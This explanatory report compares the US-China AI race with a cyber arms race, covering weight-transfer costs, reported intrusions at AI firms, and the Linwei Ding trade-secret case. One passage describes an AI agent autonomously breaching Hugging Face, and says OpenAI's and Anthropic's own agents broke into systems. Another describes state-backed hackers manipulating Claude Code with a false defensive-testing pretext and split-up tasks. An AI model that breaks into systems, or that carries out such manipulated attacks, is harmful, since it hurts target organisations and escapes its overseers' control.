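# The AI race between states as a cyber arms race: talent, stolen know-how and the security of model weights

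## What is being raced for, and why compare it with a cyber arms race?

The AI race between states is the competition, mainly between the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and use them in the economy, government and war. Private companies build most of these systems, and those that train models at or near the best current capability are called frontier developers. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of what these companies have is software, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and staff expertise. A rival state can develop its own, but it can also copy the files and hire the people. This makes the contest resemble a cyber arms race, in which governments build up secret tools for breaking into each other's computers.

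Governments care about AI, a largely commercial technology, because earlier technologies gave an advantage to the countries that adopted them first. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, compares AI with industrialisation in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China six and India less than two, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Scharre thinks the larger long-run advantages of AI may also come from civilian use, through productivity and growth. The parallel is loose, and it concerns adopting machines, which a country can do without having invented them.

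### What a frontier model consists of

A frontier model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, set by a number called a weight. During training, the network predicts something about a piece of text or an image, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from over 100 experts, describes training one model on billions or trillions of examples. The model weights are the final values of these numbers, stored as a set of files. Anyone who has the files and enough chips can run the model, and anyone with access to the files can copy them without removing the owner's copy.

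Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone may download these open-weight models, though the developer may keep the data and code behind them private. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers send it requests through a website or programming interface. No state needs to steal an open-weight model, so theft matters for closed models and for unreleased models that developers keep for their own use.

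Training code is the software that feeds data to the network, spreads the work over the chips and updates the weights. It too consists of files that a thief can copy, but running it requires chips and engineers. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training, the first stage of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Code written for one company's machines also needs engineers who can make it work on another's.

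The data starts as text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. Staff and contractors then clean, filter and label it. A rival can gather the raw material for itself, but cleaning and labelling it takes a lot of labour, and a thief can copy the finished data as well.

Algorithmic insights are know-how about building and training models, including which network designs, data mixtures and training settings work at full size and which looked promising but failed. Some of this is recorded in code and documents that a thief can copy, and some is known only to the people who ran the experiments. It is expensive to acquire. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth of that going to the final runs that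 produced released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research. A competitor who learns what worked could skip much of this exploration. If Chinese followers were doing so, final runs should take up a larger share of their computing budgets than of OpenAI's. The share was 9.6 percent at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure fits this prediction but Z.ai's hardly does, and Denain and Wu call the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

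AI developers already share part of the know-how. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares techniques that all developers share with those that belong to one company, and finds the two equally important in making models cheaper to train for a given performance. Company secrets matter most for small, efficient models, while performance at the frontier depends mainly on scale, meaning the amount of computing used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the innovations it tested in experiments gave small gains, less than tenfold all together, and its extrapolations suggest that the larger historical gains depend on scale. An insight from a company with a hundred thousand chips may therefore be much less useful to one with a thousand.

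Employees who leave take their insights with them even if they take no files, so a rival can get those insights by hiring them. Research staff are also expensive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the costs and computing needs of AI, found in a 2024 study that research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model, hardware 47 to 67 percent and energy the small remainder.

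That leaves compute, the processing power of specialised chips, which developers use both to train models and to run them. Nobody can send a chip over a network, so a state or company has to make chips, buy them, smuggle them or rent time on someone else's. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax does all its research on rented machines.

### Copying a model and training one

A model with one trillion parameters has, for practical purposes, one trillion weights. If each weight takes up one byte, the model occupies 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte. A byte is eight bits, so that is 8 × 10¹² bits. An ordinary fast office connection carries one gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second, so transferring the model would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

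Real models are close to this. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2, an open-weight model with one trillion parameters, in July 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, gives its download size as 958.52 gigabytes, which would take 2.1 hours on the same line. He also relays a developer's report that a compressed version, at half a byte per parameter, runs at a usable speed on two Apple desktop computers. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) records that the successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters but takes up 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per parameter and three and a half hours of transfer. File sizes have grown more slowly than parameter counts, which helps anyone who wants to move a model. These times assume an open line at full speed, and a developer that monitors or throttles its outgoing traffic can make the transfer much slower.

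Training a model takes far more resources than downloading one. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's model Grok 4 took 246 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chip, or about 28,000 years on a single chip, along with 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and about $490 million. The estimate is rough because xAI's public statements were vague, and the comparison is inexact because Grok 4 and Kimi K2 are different models from different companies. But even at a tenth of the estimated cost, training Grok 4 would have taken $49 million, while Kimi K2 can be downloaded in an afternoon.

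### Missiles, cyber tools and AI

Traditional arms races involved weapons that each side could count, if imperfectly. Scharre's examples are the British and German navies before the First World War and the American and Soviet nuclear forces of the Cold War. A battleship takes years to build in a known shipyard. Missile plans are worth stealing, but the thief still has to build the missile.

Cyber tools behave differently. One example is EternalBlue, code that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows and that Microsoft said came from the US National Security Agency. No outsider could have counted it before a group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, after which anyone with modest skill could use it. By May, other attackers had built it into WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and demanded payment. The US government did not publicly blame North Korea for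 the attack until December.

| | Missiles | Secret cyber tools | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can count | Silos, launchers, submarines | Very little before an attack | Data centres and chips, though not the models inside |
| How a rival gets the same thing | Builds it, even with stolen plans | Copies the code or finds the same flaw | Copies weights and code, hires staff, and still has to find chips |
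| What production depends on | Factories and large budgets | A few skilled people | Skilled people, and billions of dollars in hardware |
| How easily a victim traces the act | Sensors show where a launch came from | Tracing an attack can take months | The owner keeps the original and may not notice a theft |
| Main use | Military | Spying and sabotage | Mostly civilian |

AI and cyber tools are most alike in what a thief would want from them. A closed model is hidden on a server, a copy works as well as the original, and the know-how belongs to specialists who can change employers. The two fields also overlap. Bengio and colleagues report, based on AI companies' own security analyses, that state-linked groups already use AI tools in their cyber operations, so states are racing partly for a better way to make cyber tools. However, the two lose their value differently. EternalBlue stopped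 working on every machine whose owner had installed Microsoft's patch. No patch can disable a stolen model, which keeps running as before and loses value only as better models appear.

The AI race differs from a cyber arms race in its need for large, expensive hardware. A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power, as much as a large power station produces, needs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and, Epoch AI reports, internally forecasts more than ten in 2027. Sites this large are known to neighbours and electricity companies and visible in satellite images. Even chip smuggling can show up in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this mismatch as consistent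 with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade statistics can disagree for other reasons. Scarce, bulky hardware gives governments something to control, which is why the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. A government can count a rival's data centres, much as it once counted missile silos, but it may still not know how good the models inside them are.

The other difference is who uses the product. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. An exploit like EternalBlue has little use except breaking into computers, but the same AI model may help an intelligence service write malicious code and help a student with an essay.

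### The dispute over the term

Politicians took up the phrase "AI arms race" early. In a 2019 debate, Andrew Yang, then a candidate for the US presidency, said the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now", as quoted in Foreign Policy (2019). The researcher Heather Roff had already objected that April, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the frame "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre quotes her and develops the objection, arguing that AI is no more a weapon than electricity or the internal combustion engine, and that countries may well be racing to adopt it across their industries without being in an arms race.

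He then applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as abnormal and simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more nations. The growth has to come from military rivalry, and the rivals need roughly comparable strength and closely connected defence policies. Wallace estimated that military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms, but by more than 10 percent, and sometimes 20 to 25, in an arms race. Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on rivalry and strength, but finds that they do not meet the one on spending. An outside estimate put US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and spoke of an "adoption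 competition", in which the advantage goes to the organisations that learn to use the technology.

Company spending has since grown far faster than anything in Wallace's scheme. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Scharre argued in 2021 that most private investment in AI does not go into weapons, so adding it to the total makes the word "arms" fit worse. That still seems right as a reading of Wallace's definition, but it also shows how much the definition leaves out, since a government may see a private company's model as a strategic asset without paying for it from the defence budget.

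Another objection is that the phrase itself does harm. Scharre wrote in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, which would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Two years later he supported this with an example from military procurement. Under schedule pressure, the V-22 Osprey aircraft programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash in 2000, killing 19 people. This is good evidence that rushing can be deadly, but the deadline concerned funding, and Scharre does not tie it to a foreign rival. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, Haydn Belfield and a co-author note that fears of an adversary's nuclear progress were sometimes overblown and could lead a state to arm in ways that suited its situation badly. Katja Grace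 (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a competitor who cares only about itself. If so, the word "race" is as doubtful as "arms".

None of this removes the reasons for spying. Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis defined in 1978 as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. If one state's companies build a model that could help its armed forces or its hackers, a rival that cannot see the model has good reason to find out what it does and, if copying costs far less than training, to try to copy it. The first state then has reason to hide its work. These steps follow from rivalry and the low cost of copying, and would follow even between commercial competitors with no armies. The comparison with cyber tools depends only on those two conditions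 because it concerns how secrets get out, so it can hold even if Wallace's test is not met.

People who work on AI security already reason this way. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Their top-ranked priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. This is expert opinion, and three of the paper's authors have a commercial interest in it. They work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and disclose that it could profit if governments and companies adopted the recommendations.

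## Have states broken into AI developers?

Hackers working for states have broken into technology companies' email and source code. A group linked to China also spent more than a year inside American and Canadian research institutions, looking for research on AI and other subjects. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has taken the weights of a frontier model. There is little public evidence, and most of it comes from the victims or from companies that sell protection against such attacks. They usually publish their conclusion about who was responsible but not most of the evidence for it.

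| Target and date | Who acted | What they reached | Strength of the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum, early 2023 | Perhaps a private individual | Staff discussions of its technology | Weak: executives' belief |
| Research institutions in North America, 2023 to 2025 | A group linked to China | Email and research data | Moderate: a judgement from methods and targets |
| Microsoft, from November 2023 | Russia's foreign intelligence service | Executives' email, later some source code | Strong: the company and several governments agree |
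| OpenAI's staff, 2024 | A group probably based in China | Nothing at work addresses, according to OpenAI | Moderate for the country, weak for state control |
| Mercor, a supplier to AI developers, 2026 | A criminal group | About four terabytes of data | Moderate: press reports |
| A healthcare company, spring 2026 | Extortionists | A proprietary AI model and drug research | Strong for the motive, but no public name |

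### Intrusions at AI companies

Early in 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's products and technologies. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the intruder took details about the design of the technology but apparently no training data, algorithms or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board that April. The public learned of the breach over a year later from the New York Times, which reported that executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. OpenAI has not published its reasons for believing this. Even if the intruder took no algorithms, they may have seen algorithmic insights that researchers had shared in the forum.

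The first known attempt to break into OpenAI from China came in 2024. It was a phishing attack, which uses messages to trick people into opening a harmful file or giving away a password. OpenAI reported that October that a group it called SweetSpecter had written to employees, posing as ChatGPT users who needed help, and attached a file that would have let the attackers control the computer, take screenshots and copy documents. OpenAI said its filters stopped the messages before they reached company inboxes. The security company Proofpoint had described what appears to be the same campaign in May, with fewer than ten recipients, all apparently connected to one American AI organisation. OpenAI called the group a suspected China-based adversary, but that does not establish that it worked for the Chinese government. Proofpoint said it could not tie the campaign to a particular state objective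 with high confidence.

The attribution is much firmer for the intrusion at Microsoft, which Bengio and colleagues list among the breaches at AI companies. Microsoft blamed a group that the American and British governments had already identified as part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. From late November 2023 the hackers tried common passwords on many accounts until one opened an old test account, and then reached senior executives' email. In January 2024 Microsoft said it had no evidence that they had reached source code or AI systems, but in March it said they had used information from the stolen email to get into some of its source code repositories. A company's first statement about what an intruder reached can therefore be sincere but incomplete. This was a case of a state breaking into an AI company, but there is no sign that it was after the AI. The hackers began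 by searching the email for what Microsoft knew about them, and Microsoft has not said that the code was related to AI.

Attackers can also go through a developer's suppliers. In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI models. A second group, Lapsus$, used that code to break into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on models and handles data for their developers. Tom's Hardware reports that the thieves allegedly took about four terabytes, and that outsiders used information from the breach to gain access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model available only to selected customers. The outsiders could send requests to the model but did not obtain its weights. If the four-terabyte figure is right, the thieves took about four times as much data from an AI supplier as they would need to take to steal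 Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model.

No state appears in the Mercor case, and an attack's sophistication has become a less reliable clue to who is behind it. When Axios published *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* in July 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face had not publicly named its attacker. DW later reported that the attacker was a frontier developer's own AI running autonomously.

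### What Google reported in September 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the part of Google that tracks hackers, gives the broadest public account of attacks on AI assets. In February 2026 Google said it had not seen advanced hacking groups of the kind states run attack frontier models or generative AI products directly. The attacks it had seen were attempts by private companies and researchers at distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, covers April to June. By then, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, both espionage groups and extortion gangs were increasingly targeting proprietary AI research and models. They targeted government, military and healthcare organisations as well as AI companies.

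Criminals stole the models and source code in these cases. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated several extortion cases in which attackers took models, code and prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies in North America and Europe, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). At one healthcare company, outsiders took a proprietary model and drug research and demanded money to keep them private. A company that makes AI media tools lost source code, prompts, model scripts and secrets such as passwords, according to Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026). Google has not named either company, and press accounts do not describe the size or quality of the stolen model.

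The espionage case concerns a group that Google calls UNC6508. "UNC" stands for "uncategorised", Google's label for activity it has not yet matched to a known group. According to Reuters' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*, the group exploited flaws in September 2023 in servers running REDCap, a program that research institutions use for surveys and databases. It then used its own malware to capture staff logins, which gave it access to the wider networks. The hackers automatically forwarded every email containing any of nearly 150 search terms to a Gmail account they controlled. The terms included staff members' phone numbers and email addresses, as well as phrases from military strategy, advanced technology and medicine. The activity continued until November 2025.

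Infosecurity Magazine describes UNC6508 as specifically targeting proprietary AI research. Reuters describes a broader collection effort that covered AI along with drones, cyber warfare, defence intelligence, Indo-Pacific strategy and medical research, and whose known victims were academic, medical and military institutions. The campaign shows that someone with interests like China's wanted AI research and pursued it patiently. It is not evidence of a break-in at OpenAI, Anthropic or a similar company.

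Google's attribution of the campaign is also cautious. Luke McNamara, GTIG's deputy chief analyst, told Reuters that the methods were broadly consistent with many years of Chinese-linked hacking. GTIG described the targeting as "aligned with the strategic interests of the People's Republic of China", according to Gizmodo. GTIG does not name a ministry or military unit in either statement. Inferring a sponsor from the choice of targets also partly assumes the motive that the attribution is supposed to establish. Google may have stronger evidence that it does not publish, but it sells security services and is one of the companies whose models are at risk.

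The September findings also make it harder to tell who is behind a break-in. TeamPCP collects logins for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Mitchell reports that average black-market prices for logins to services such as Claude and Gemini more than doubled during 2026. An intelligence service could buy access in the same market. Investigators who traced the original break-in would then find a criminal group, because the state would have become involved only after the sale.

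CrowdStrike, an American security company, attributes 58 percent of state-sponsored attacks on technology firms to groups linked to China. This figure is often used as evidence about AI developers, though the category of technology firms is far broader. It can include only attacks that CrowdStrike learned of and was able to attribute to a state. Because it is a percentage, it does not show how many attacks there were, how many succeeded or what they reached. CrowdStrike also has few customers in China, so it would be unlikely to count an American operation against a Chinese technology company.

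### A state-backed group as a customer

A state can also use a developer's model without stealing it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, to target about 30 other organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attacks succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic said it was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

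The hackers told Claude that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for four to six decisions per campaign. Claude also made things up, including passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

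Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, closed the accounts and told the victims it had identified. Several security researchers criticised its public report for omitting the victims' names and the technical traces, such as internet addresses and malware samples, that others would need to check the attribution. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. It had an unusually good view of the attack because it could read what the hackers typed, but outsiders have to rely on its account of who they were.

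Google has since described more groups that use its model Gemini in a similar way. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) lists groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea. One of the Chinese groups used Gemini at every stage from gathering intelligence to influence operations. The Iranian group used AI to find email addresses and write convincing messages in local languages, and the North Korean group used it to help steal cryptocurrency. Another Chinese group tried to design a system that would probe networks by itself. SiliconANGLE reports that the group never got beyond trying to build the system, and that Google had not seen any fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. That matches GTG-1002, where people still made the main decisions.

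Developers can detect hackers' use of AI only when the hackers use their commercial services. UNC6508 appears to have avoided detection by running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had already broken into, which gave it free compute and kept its requests out of any developer's logs. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion article by an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. The UNC6508 case supports the claim about detection. If more groups work this way, developers will report fewer cases like GTG-1002 even if attacks increase.

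### How much the lack of known weight thefts proves

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Two earlier leaks of weights appear to have come from people with legitimate access. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers, and in early 2024 the French developer Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. The best-documented theft of AI secrets for use in China also involved an insider, the Google engineer Linwei Ding, who copied files that his job allowed him to open.

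The main new case since December 2025 is the healthcare extortion case, which involves neither a frontier model nor a state. In the autumn of 2026, Alper still wrote in a Reuters story, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases of stolen weights had come to light. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models. One of its five findings is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, but stolen weights do not appear in any of the five headings. The report also has a classified annex, so Congress may know more than it has published.

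How reassuring this is depends on how likely a theft is to become public. Suppose the victim has a 40 percent chance of noticing a theft, and a theft that is noticed has a 50 percent chance of being made public. Each theft then has an 80 percent chance (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) of staying out of the public record. If there had been three thefts, and each became public independently of the others, the chance that all three remained unknown to the public would be 0.8³, or 51 percent.

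| Chance that a theft becomes public | One theft, none known | Three thefts, none known | Ten thefts, none known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 95 percent | 86 percent | 60 percent |
| 20 percent | 80 percent | 51 percent | 11 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 13 percent | 0.1 percent |

These percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. If each theft had a 20 percent chance of becoming known, it would take 14 thefts for the chance of hearing about none of them to fall below 5 percent. Hearing of no thefts is still weak evidence that none happened. Someone who initially thought three thefts and no thefts equally likely should then lower the chance of three from one half to about one third (0.51 / 1.51). These calculations also assume that each theft is discovered independently. If one intelligence service had carried out all three by the same method, investigators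 would probably find all of them or none, and the chance of hearing about none would be closer to 80 percent than to 51.

The known cases suggest that detection and disclosure often fail or take a long time. UNC6508 worked for more than a year before anyone detected it, and Google made the campaign public 33 months after it began. OpenAI knew about the forum intrusion within months and said nothing in public. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the United States has no comprehensive federal rule guaranteeing public disclosure. A victim could therefore already know about a theft in 2025 or 2026 that the public has not heard of.

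There are also reasons to think that the chance of discovery is not tiny. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed embarrassing break-ins by their own AI agents, despite what Colville calls weak legal oversight. American officials who want tighter controls on China could use a proven case to argue for them. In the autumn of 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to reach their weights, Alper reports. Their answers could reveal any undisclosed near misses, but would not cover thefts that the companies failed to notice.

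### China's denials and its own accusations

Reuters reports that Beijing regularly denies carrying out or condoning illegal hacking. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately comment on UNC6508. China also presents itself as a victim. In December 2024 its national computer emergency centre, CNCERT, accused American intelligence of attacking two Chinese technology organisations, one working on advanced materials and the other on smart energy and digital information, to steal trade secrets. In January 2025 DeepSeek limited new registrations, citing large-scale malicious attacks, and the Chinese security company QiAnXin told state media that the attacks came from internet addresses in the United States. This is weak evidence that the attackers were there, because attackers often route their traffic through other countries and an address identifies only the last computer in the chain.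 Google says that people who collect its models' outputs for distillation hide behind intermediary servers in this way.

The best-documented American operation against a Chinese technology company is the National Security Agency's break-in to the servers of Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment. It did not involve AI. The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported the break-in in 2014, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Der Spiegel reported that the agency had reached internal email and the source code of some products. The documents came from the agency's own files, which makes them stronger evidence than most of what either country has published about the other. The White House responded that it does not pass intelligence to American companies to make them more competitive. That response relies on a distinction between spying for national security and spying for profit, which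 is harder to apply when the secret is a commercial AI model that a government considers strategic.

Almost all the detailed reports in English come from American companies, the American government or journalists who rely on them. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but not to the public, Colville writes, and Chinese AI developers often withhold details of their safety tests. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that its model had found, then removed it and said that future findings would appear in state databases. If the United States had broken into DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the Chinese government might know and keep quiet. American intelligence services would have as much reason to want the two companies' unreleased models, training data and internal research as Chinese services have to want OpenAI's.

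## What can the law do about an insider who takes AI secrets abroad?

If an employee copies files that his job allows him to open, a prosecutor has to charge him with theft or espionage rather than hacking, because he hasn't broken into anything. The main test so far is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. In January 2026 an American jury found him guilty of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which is trade-secret theft intended or known to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions, and in September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The courts could punish Ding because he was in California, but they never reached the Chinese companies involved, and the US government has since turned to sanctions against those companies.

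### What Ding copied

Ding came to the United States from China in 2010 for a master's degree, joined Google in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021, according to NDTV Profit. He worked on Google's supercomputing data centres. In May 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop. He then turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. He continued until spring 2023. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages.

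The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a smaller figure, more than 2,000 pages, for the material containing trade secrets. These pages described:

- Google's Tensor Processing Units, the AI chips it designs for itself, and its systems built on graphics processors, the more widely sold kind of AI chip;
- the software that lets the chips communicate and carry out tasks;
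- the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer;
- the SmartNIC, a network card that speeds up traffic inside Google's AI supercomputers.

Ding took know-how about building the machines that train models, but no model weights. A company with the design of a Tensor Processing Unit still needs a factory that can make it. The software for connecting chips is probably easier to adapt to other hardware. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

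Around June 2022, while still at Google, he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, an early-stage Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and acting as its chief executive. NDTV Profit, citing the broadcaster KQED, reports that he had an intern use his Google badge while he was pitching the venture in China, so that he would appear to be at the office. In late 2023 he applied to a government programme in Shanghai for attracting experts, and wrote that he wanted to bring China's computing infrastructure to a level "on par with the international level". That December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files from the cloud account to his own computer.

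### The two offences

Congress created both offences in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. They are sections 1831 and 1832 of title 18 of the US Code.

| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A trade secret | A trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Act | Knowingly taking, copying, uploading, downloading or sending it without permission, or knowingly receiving a stolen one | The same |
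| Benefit | The person intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | The person intends to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner |
| Harm to the owner | Not an element | The person intends or knows that the offence will injure the owner |
| Maximum for an individual, per count | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and $250,000 |

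Both sections also cover attempts and conspiracies. Information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Ding's defence argued mainly that Google's documents did not fit this definition, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). The jury rejected that argument.

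A company can be a foreign "instrumentality" if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it. The benefit does not have to be financial, and the government need not have requested or received the secret. Prosecutors must prove the thief's own intention or knowledge. They usually do so with messages, payments or a documented relationship, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

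### How the espionage convictions fell

Prosecutors divided the stolen material into seven categories and charged Ding with both offences for each, a total of 14 counts. The jury convicted him on every count on 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI.

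Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected their claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that on 29 June he also refused a new trial on the remaining grounds, but put off deciding whether the government had proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese state.

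The theft itself was easy to prove. Ding copied the files over about a year by a roundabout method, then pitched investors a business based on Google's technology. A jury could infer from this that he knew what he was doing, meant to profit and knew it would harm Google.

His intention towards the Chinese government was harder to prove because of the dates. The prosecution had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, when he uploaded them. Its evidence that he wanted to work with entities controlled by the Chinese government came from September and October 2023. Someone who copies files to start a business and looks for a state partner months later may not have had that partner in mind while copying. Chhabria told prosecutors at a hearing that it was a "real stretch" for a reasonable jury to find beyond reasonable doubt that Ding had that intention when he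 uploaded the files.

The December download came after the contacts with state entities, so it could have connected the theft to them. But economic espionage requires a theft, and Chhabria said the government had never argued at trial that the download was one. In his view, Ding had already completed the crime in April. One prosecutor replied that the uploads and the download were a single continuing offence, with the same secrets and the same goal. Another argued that a jury could find that Ding had planned to work with the Chinese government as early as May 2022. Ding's lawyer answered that the prosecution could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences" and could not change its case afterwards.

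On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts but upheld his convictions on the seven theft counts. He found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called Ding's conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Atkins, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, 2026). Two defence lawyers, Adams and Brown, conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent.

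The statute covers companies that a state controls. The Next Web's alternative explanation for the acquittal is therefore incomplete, because it says only that Ding had ties to Chinese technology companies and not to the state. The Justice Department said the trial evidence showed that Ding meant to help two state-controlled entities, one with an AI supercomputer and the other with custom chips. The difficulty was in connecting that aim to the theft.

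The ruling may therefore matter less for later cases than the headlines suggested. A prosecutor with similar facts could charge the later download as a separate theft, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. A more lasting difficulty is that engineers who start companies often look for backers after they have the technology. In China those backers may well include state funds or state-owned customers. The state then benefits from the theft, even though nobody stole the technology for that purpose.

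The Justice Department is appealing, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), an Associated Press report of 20 October on ABC News. The Next Web calls the standard for such an appeal demanding, but prosecutors have some advantages. The appeals court examines the evidence afresh and in the light most favourable to the jury's verdict. If it disagrees with Chhabria, it can restore the convictions without a new trial.

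### The sentence

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. The seven theft counts carried a maximum of 70 years, but federal judges must start from sentencing guidelines, and the guideline range here was zero to six months. Judges may depart from the guidelines, and Chhabria went above the range because he thought it did not reflect the seriousness of what he called a systematic and brazen attempt to take Google's property. He refused the defence's request for three months of home confinement and said that a sentence without prison would not deter others.

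That range seems oddly low for the theft of AI secrets from one of the world's largest companies. The guidelines for theft depend heavily on the owner's financial loss, so the court seems to have counted little loss. Google still had its files, and nobody has publicly shown that Zhisuan used them to build a supercomputer. A thief caught before using a secret may have caused almost no loss that a court can measure, even if the secret could have saved a rival years of work.

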